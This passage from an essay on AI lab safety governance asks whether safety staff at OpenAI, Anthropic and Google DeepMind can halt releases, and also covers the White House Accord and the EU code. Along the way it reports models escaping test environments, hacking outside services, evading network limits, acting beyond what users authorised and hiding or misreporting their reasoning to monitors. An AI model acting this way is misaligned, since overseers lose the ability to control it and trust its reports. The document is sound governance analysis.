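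An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said the tests were adequate but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

Nothing in this report shows that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release, and a week of testing may have been enough for a model with modest capabilities. The problem is that leadership set the release date before the testing. Similarly, the shipyard that tested USS Thresher's pipe joints before its last voyage was not allowed to delay the ship for the tests. Safety staff who can report problems but cannot get more time for testing may miss problems they would otherwise have reported.

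### The July breach and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had let some employees use a model built for very long tasks, then paused their access after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains.

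OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them as they met new security requirements. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the breach, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

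For two weeks, OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning*, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI's announcement does not identify who ordered the pause or mention the SAG. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the decision to reporters. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said researchers could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, "as long as it takes". The requirements therefore bound the people running the experiments, but this does not show whether safety staff could have imposed them on Altman.

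The framework probably had some influence, because since 2025 it had committed OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Executives who wanted to continue would have had to explain why a published rule didn't apply. But leadership can change this rule after hearing the SAG's recommendation, whereas a medicines manufacturer cannot change a tablet's registered specification on its own.

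The halt was also only partial, as some Astra training continued under stricter security. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI said it had added stronger safeguards for the release. If those safeguards were adequate, the system worked as intended and four weeks of extra work made a dangerous model fit to sell. Under Appendix B, leadership had the final say on whether they were adequate.

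### Monitoring and the right to stop a run

After the breach, OpenAI gave some of its staff something close to a right to stop work. An automated system now monitors training for signs that a model is stealing data, evading safeguards or otherwise misbehaving. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

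This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the Navy's does, so an unexplained alert is enough to stop a run. A dangerous run can still continue for up to an hour, and the power to stop a run covers only activity that sets off an alert. Like a refinery worker's right to stop a job, this power can't be used to object to a launch date or a shortage of testers.

OpenAI has also built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

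OpenAI stopped training again in September. On 20 September, a research model in training got round the company's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, but does not say who gave the order.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. *Inference* is the computing needed to run a model, both during reinforcement learning and when customers use it. If the monitored work needs $50 million of inference, monitoring it costs about $10 million more. If that work makes up 30 percent of all the company's computing, monitoring adds 6 percent to the total. This figure is separate from the 20 percent promised to the Superalignment team, which was for research on how to make models safe.

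OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it bears the expense itself. It also said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act. Neither its August announcement nor Axios' report of the change gives a figure, so outsiders can't tell how much computing power OpenAI moved to safety or whether it came close to the share promised in 2023.

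OpenAI complained later in the year that the pauses had also put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company had slowed down without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. It wants shared standards partly so that developers who take more precautions don't fall behind. A safety team with a veto would face the same problem, because it could stop its own company's model but not a rival's.

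### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched 25 days earlier. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task got difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between such persistence and staying within limits.

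The Wall Street Journal first reported the story. According to passages quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not one of those whose training it had stopped after the incident on 20 September.

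Safety staff found the problem, and the company held the model back. Under Appendix B, the final decision would have belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, but neither CBS News nor the quoted passages identify who made it. According to thezvi, Altman treated the decision as a normal part of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

Executives most likely followed advice they agreed with. If Jain had held a veto, outsiders would have seen the same result. To tell the two apart, we would need a case in which safety staff refused to approve a model, executives wanted to release it anyway, and it stayed unreleased. No executive is known to have wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra over the objections.

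It was also a fairly easy case for executives, because a model that misreports its work and oversteps its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI's current model was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. The decision did have a downside, since OpenAI had planned the release for October and thezvi thought that its competitor Anthropic had the lead at the time. Executives would face a harder decision over a model that customers love and that follows instructions well, but that might help someone make a biological weapon.

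The journalist Jasper Jackson gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the decision. But he argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. On that view, moving the decision from Altman to Jain would not solve the problem, since both work for OpenAI.

### A veto over training, but not over release

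The next day OpenAI published guidelines that would give its safety leadership a veto over large reinforcement-learning runs. Before such a run, the team in charge would submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough. Several senior managers would review it, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

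The head of safety could refuse without first persuading the other reviewers. This power would be a full veto if the chief executive could not reverse the refusal. Under the guidelines, the managers in charge of a run would also be responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. By contrast, BP's bonus scheme at Texas City gave cost more weight than safety.

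The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not internal or external deployment. If OpenAI adopted them alongside the existing Appendix B, the head of safety could stop the company from training a model but could only advise against selling it. This is odd, but there is some logic to it, because a model can escape or cause damage during training, before anyone has decided to release it.

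OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. IT之家 reports that the company had begun putting the guidelines into practice but expected to revise them. A veto is less useful when nobody agrees what a good safety case should contain. Unlike an inspector measuring a hull fitting, the head of safety may have to judge whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

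thezvi would give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff as well, so that they don't all sit at one level of management. This would protect against a group of senior managers who share the same blind spot. It would also make it more likely that one overcautious person could hold up a run that everyone else had good reason to think was safe.

By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI said the new requirements were slowing its releases. A required review is harder to skip than the SAG's advice, because leadership may make decisions without that advice. But it is a veto only if executives cannot overrule a failed review, and Appendix B still leaves the final decision on releases to them.

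Outsiders may soon see more of how this works. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and of how OpenAI intervened, which could help show whether staff pause runs when the rules require it. Meanwhile, California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

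### Should leadership lose the power to override?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommended in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the SAG.

The index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which OpenAI answered. Seven outside experts then graded each area, choosing how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. OpenAI got a C overall, second to Anthropic's C+, and a C for governance and accountability.

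These grades are expert opinions about policies and practices, and they can't show that a binding SAG would prevent accidents. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the July breach. Its recommendation is still a reasonable response to Appendix B, since an advisory group offers the least protection when executives most want to ignore it. The summer's incidents strengthen the case for another of the institute's recommendations, to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

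There is, however, a good case for keeping one accountable decision-maker. If the chief executive makes the final decision, the board knows whom to question or dismiss. If the SAG could block a release, the chief executive could blame the group for a late product, and the group could blame the chief executive for giving it too little time to test. For similar reasons, Michael Griffin wanted clear responsibility when he reorganised NASA's technical authority in 2006.

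The SAG also has a narrower job than the chief executive. It looks for severe harm and is not responsible for weighing what is lost by delaying a release, even when the model could help defenders find and fix security flaws. The ban on filibustering makes sense for the same reason. Without it, the group could stop a release by not reaching a conclusion, and would never have to defend a refusal.

But accountability is a poor safeguard against the harms this framework covers. Dismissing a chief executive after thousands of people have died does not help the victims, and no company could easily pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Accountability also requires the board and the public to know that leadership overruled its advisers. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but the framework does not specifically require it to disclose any disagreement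 from the SAG.

OpenAI could fix that without giving the SAG a veto. It could require leadership to send the board written reasons for rejecting the group's advice before the release. This would resemble NASA's formal dissent, and it would take little effort when the chief executive had good reasons for rejecting the advice.

If OpenAI made the SAG's recommendations binding, it would also have to change how it chooses the members. Leadership appoints them for one year at a time and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A chief executive who could no longer overrule the SAG could wait a few months and appoint more agreeable members. The director of Naval Reactors, by contrast, serves for eight years.

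## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: an approving officer and an unclear line of decision

OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations and leadership decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a share of the decision. The current rules for the job are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and deals with catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy is voluntary, and a separate document covers the company's legal duties, according to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*.

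### From risk report to decision

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report*, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The process has four steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees, and usually some outsiders, look for gaps and weak methods.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the draft and the comments. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
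4. They send their decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board of directors and to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Step 3 most naturally reads as requiring both people to agree, because the RSO's duties include approving development and deployment decisions. On that reading, the RSO can stop a model by refusing, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two people. It also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or can dismiss them, and a chief executive who could replace the RSO at will could get around a refusal by appointing someone else.

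Step 4 helps employees who object, because their written comments reach the directors even if the chief executive rejected them. OpenAI's Appendix B has no such rule. However, the comments arrive after the decision, so the directors would have to reverse it.

The process also lags behind the release and use of new models. Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for each release, although it publishes a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, and employees may have been using the model throughout that period.

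One of the RSO's two duties that affect business decisions is to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Suppose a drug company offered Anthropic $300 million a year for a version of Claude with weaker biology filters. The RSO would have to check whether the deal kept the protections that Anthropic has promised to maintain. However, the policy doesn't expressly let the officer block a contract.

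The RSO also oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". This goes further than Appendix B, which leaves resources to OpenAI's leadership, but the duty comes with no set budget, number of staff or share of the company's chips. If the safety teams had too few chips, the RSO would still have to get more from whoever controls the supply.

### Kaplan's two jobs

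Jared Kaplan took over as RSO in 2024 and apparently still holds the post. He is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, the title he used in December when he published data on how quickly the company's models had improved (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's science consists largely of building more capable models, so he fits the definition of an executive much better than that of safety staff.

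This has advantages. A chief executive can't easily ignore a co-founder, and Kaplan understands the technology better than most directors could. He also seems to take the danger seriously. In the same article he wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". (*Alignment* means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and *recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable successors.)

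But Kaplan has both safety and management responsibilities, as Bob Lund did at Thiokol. Lund was told to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and Kaplan could make that switch without anyone telling him to. After Columbia, investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost, partly so that nobody would be in this position. Naval Reactors shows that one person can hold both kinds of responsibility and still have an excellent record. However, its director doesn't have to compete for customers and has no ownership stake in the program, while Anthropic does compete for customers and Kaplan presumably owns a good deal of the company.

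The arrangement therefore depends heavily on who holds the post. The policy requires only "a designated member of staff", so a later RSO could be a full-time safety researcher or the head of sales.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the arrangement the company announced in 2023, they elect some of its directors and will eventually elect a majority. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also promised them regular briefings.

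The trustees and directors usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. But when a decision relies heavily on *marginal risk* (the danger Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' models), both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

This kind of argument needs more scrutiny. Suppose four companies are about to sell equally dangerous models, and any one of the models would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. An attacker needs only one of them, so the other three add almost nothing. Each company can truthfully claim that its own release makes little difference if the other three go ahead, but when all four release their models, the yearly chance of a catastrophe still rises by the full 1 in 1,000.

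The approval requirement gives people outside management a real veto. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major role" in a decision. But it makes the RSO responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the officer may be able to decide whether the trustees get a vote.

Anthropic already has a better rule for a similar question. It must get an outside review if a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that too much is missing. If any of the four could also declare that a decision relied on marginal risk, the two executives could not keep the decision from the trustees by classifying it differently.

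### The dropped promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to stop. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change partly to competition. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also thought it could not meet some of the future requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not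 possible".

Another reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A medicines factory can reject a tablet with 92 percent of the dose because everyone agreed on a minimum of 95 percent beforehand, but nobody has an equivalent number for a model's ability to help make a weapon.

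The old rule may have discouraged honesty about whether a model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's argument that it had an incentive not to declare a crossing, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Shuttle managers had a similar reason not to classify foam loss as an anomaly.

Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, most of which involve "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

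| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
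| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is the most worrying case and probably the most likely. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may still pause in that case, but the decision would belong to the chief executive and the RSO, or to the board and the Trust if marginal risk played a major role.

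Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first. They argue that it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. A pause would also have been a credible sign to governments that the danger was serious. They came to view the new version more favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. An escape clause had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, and Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a commitment that nobody intends to keep.

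Other critics have been harsher. Williams and Freund report that some complained Anthropic had made the old promise seem more binding than it was, and that some lost trust in the company's commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Its reviewers described similar retreats across the industry, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a "moving goalpost".

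I find Anthropic's argument about competition reasonable but convenient for the company. It holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, and the people who judge whether that is true are the ones who profit from staying there. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since there will nearly always be a less careful competitor.

Anthropic did pause some work later in the year, though no promise required it to. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, it stopped giving outsiders unreleased models for such tests and briefly stopped running its own. It also halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is evidence that the company will sometimes slow down voluntarily. But a binding promise matters most when executives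 don't want to stop, and nothing suggests that they resisted this time.

### Using public goals to get resources

Version 3.0 also introduced the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic shares it with all full-time employees, the board and the Trust, and reports on whether it has met the goals. The company says it hopes the list will push people to do work that is otherwise hard to "prioritize and resource" because it requires sacrifices from several teams and can conflict with commercial priorities.

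Suppose a security project needs 40 engineers for a year and executives assign 25, so the work will take about 19 months. If Anthropic has published a goal of finishing in a year, it has to explain publicly a seven-month delay that might otherwise be visible only inside the company. This gives the head of the project a good argument for the other 15 engineers. A head who controlled the budget, in the sense used earlier, could simply hire them.

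Anthropic's roadmap sets goals for what its teams will achieve, whereas OpenAI promised a team 20 percent of its computing power. Outsiders can check some achievements more easily than who used which chips. But executives choose the goals, and they can choose ones they already intended to fund. Anthropic calls them goals rather than "hard commitments", and says only that it will strive not to weaken one just because it can't meet it.

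By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals: to launch ambitious research projects on information security, and to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The first was an easy target, because a company can launch a project without making anything more secure. To its credit, Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

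Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap. This would be crude, since a company can spend a lot on safety and get little for it, but it would give the RSO a figure to enforce when overseeing "sufficient resources".

### The delays of November 2026

The largest known shift of resources came from the chief executive. On 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a set of voluntary steps to go with his proposals for legislation:

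- Anthropic would begin pre-training its next generation of models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Pre-training* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.
- More than 100 additional technical employees, including some senior team leaders, would move to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved, mainly from the teams that train and run the models.
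- As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones.
- It had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough.

The first two details come from Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and the others from Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its *model weights* (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and better alignment. By then it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

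Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay would use up about half its lead. A 14-day wait would use up about a sixth, and it would recur with each new model.

Very little is known about how Anthropic reached these decisions. The RSO's duties suggest that Kaplan approved the training delay, but the published accounts don't show whether safety staff asked for it, or how long a delay they asked for. At least some safety staff agreed with the direction. When Amodei first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". As with GPT-6.1 Astra, we can't tell whether safety staff could have forced the decision.

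Anthropic had disclosed the delay before the announcement, in its IPO filing of 26 October, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. It listed the delay among its risks and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger believes that Anthropic did move the date, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But he points out that nobody outside the company can check the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. Meanwhile, the company had released new models in September and November.

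The 14-day wait has a similar weakness. It doesn't apply to research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which research falls into those categories. A project that makes Claude better at finding bugs, for example, could plausibly count as security work or as a step towards a stronger model.

Outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check some of this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that AI companies, which want to protect their trade secrets, are giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Dario’s essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. On that view, six weeks is far too short, regardless of who makes the decision.

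Moving the staff may matter more than the delay. More than 100 engineers who would have made Claude more capable are now supposed to make it safer. In most of the earlier cases, safety staff could only request such a transfer. But an executive made this one, and the policy would not stop an executive from reversing it in the spring.

### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026). The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations of it for the people monitoring them. Staff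 were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic also said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and mentioned the delay to pre-training. It had disclosed that delay in October, so the delay can't have been a response to the article.

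Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but it didn't conduct a survey. Boeing's questionnaires at least measured the percentage of employees who felt pressure. Axios also grouped the two companies together and included some people from outside them, so we can't tell how common these fears are at Anthropic or whether they are more common among its safety staff than among its other researchers.

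The report exposes a gap in Anthropic's rules. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member receives any report about the RSO. But a chief executive who takes a risk the policy allows has not breached it. An employee who thinks that decision reckless can comment on the next Risk Report, which may be months away. NASA's formal dissent process covers this kind of disagreement, and a dissent can go up to the administrator immediately.

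Keeping the strongest models for internal use would also make the release decision less important. A veto over a model's public release comes too late if the company's researchers already use it every day to build the next one.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes Google's Gemini models, also has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, set out in its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might approve the company's plan when a model approached a threshold. They were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also had the job of periodically reviewing how the company applied the framework. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can.)

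Approval is a stronger power than advice, because if a plan needs a council's approval and the council refuses, the model should be held back. But Google named the three councils only as examples of suitable bodies and did not specify which council had to approve which decision. In the framework, Google did not explain who could overrule a council, or whether its members were also responsible for releasing products on time.

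Google has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company. In July 2026, after that update, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body could halt deployment independently of executives. Consistent with that finding, the 2025 rules don't specify who would decide if the AGI Safety Council rejected a plan two weeks before the launch of a new Gemini model and the Trust and Compliance Council accepted it. At OpenAI, leadership would decide, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO would.

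This finding reflects only what outsiders can establish, and DeepMind may have clear internal rules that it hasn't published. Unlike the other two companies, DeepMind is part of a larger company, Google, so a council inside the laboratory might be able to refuse its own managers but not the Google executives who put Gemini into search and phones.

The institute wants DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and accept an independent audit. An officer would give employees and regulators one person to question. But if DeepMind, like Anthropic, chose a senior executive who also helps to build the models, it would still have nobody who could halt a deployment independently of executives.

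## Laws, voluntary commitments and the dispute over copying older industries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the rules described so far and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Companies can't change outside rules as easily. By December 2026 the main ones were an agreement between six American companies and the White House, a European code of practice, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. They call for safety teams, auditors, board committees or published safety plans, but none appears to let a developer's own safety staff refuse a release.

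### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits". Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* lists the deadlines the companies agreed with a government task force in December.

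| Layer | Task | Deadline | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models in training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Only if the company writes that into its standards |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | In place by 31 December 2026 | Unspecified |
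| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work | No |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that somebody fixes any problems | Meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, if possible | Probably, through the board's ordinary powers |

The internal team's power is the hardest to define. Suppose that two weeks before a launch, the team finds that the company's monitoring misses a fifth of the hacking attempts in a test. Under the Accord, the team must make sure somebody fixes the monitoring. But the Accord doesn't settle whether the launch has to wait, and the team and the executives would argue about that.

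The auditor's job is clearer, but it covers a company's controls and not its decision to release a model. At OpenAI, an auditor could confirm that everyone followed the procedure even though leadership rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice after it reviewed a model. The companies also choose their own auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders.

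The board committee is the most likely of the four to stop a release, because directors can normally overrule a chief executive. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024. The Accord adds direct reporting from the auditors to the directors, who would then depend less on what executives tell them. This would help only if the reports arrived before the release, which the Accord does not require.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and it states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national-security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, criticises its wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show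 that a company had broken such a promise. His criticism is slightly unfair, since the signatories also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this". But Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, noted that the document also leaves important terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports.

Martin's more serious objection is about resources. Companies have limited money, staff and computing power, and the Accord doesn't change what they gain by using them to build more capable models. For example, suppose moving some computing power from product research to monitoring would cost a company $150 million in profit and remove a 1 percent chance of a serious accident. If the accident would cost the company $5 billion, the expected saving is only $50 million, so the move loses money. If the company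 also had to pay for $20 billion of damage to other people, the expected saving would be $250 million and the move would be worth making. An internal safety team can point out the damage to other people, but it can't make the company pay for it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

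The code is much stricter about releases than the Accord. A company that signs the code may develop, sell or use a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. It must set its criteria beforehand, normally as measurable levels of capability, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If its testers measure 40 percent but think the true figure could be up to 15 points higher, the company should treat the model as having reached the threshold and hold it back until the safeguards are ready.

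Managers in the US Navy's submarine programme follow a similar order, considering cost and schedule only after an option is technically acceptable. But in the Navy, people outside the project judge what is technically acceptable, whereas a company that follows the code writes its own criteria and chooses who applies them.

The code also describes a division of responsibility that companies can adopt to show that they comply:

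- A board committee, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks of their models.
- At least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the whole system is adequate and reports to the board or another independent body.

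Jared Kaplan could not be the monitoring executive under this arrangement, because he is Anthropic's chief science officer as well as its Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could give the monitoring job to someone else, or try to show that a different structure works equally well. The code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto, so a company could separate the two jobs and still let the chief executive decide everything.

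The code covers resources in more detail than the other instruments do. It requires management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing risk, in amounts "appropriate" to the danger. The teams that test models must have enough time, and enough computing power for long tests and repeat runs. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. In 2024, before the code existed, OpenAI's staff had one week to test GPT-4o.

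A safety team could use the 20-day figure to argue about a launch date. The rest would be harder to use, because the code doesn't set a minimum budget or share of the company's chips. But companies must tell the EU's AI Office what resources they gave their testers, so executives can't give a testing team too little without either admitting it or misleading a regulator.

The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. It normally receives the company's report by the time the model goes on sale, and sometimes up to 15 business days later. Its main leverage comes afterwards, through enforcement. From 2 August 2026 the European Commission could request information, get access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

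### California, New York and Illinois

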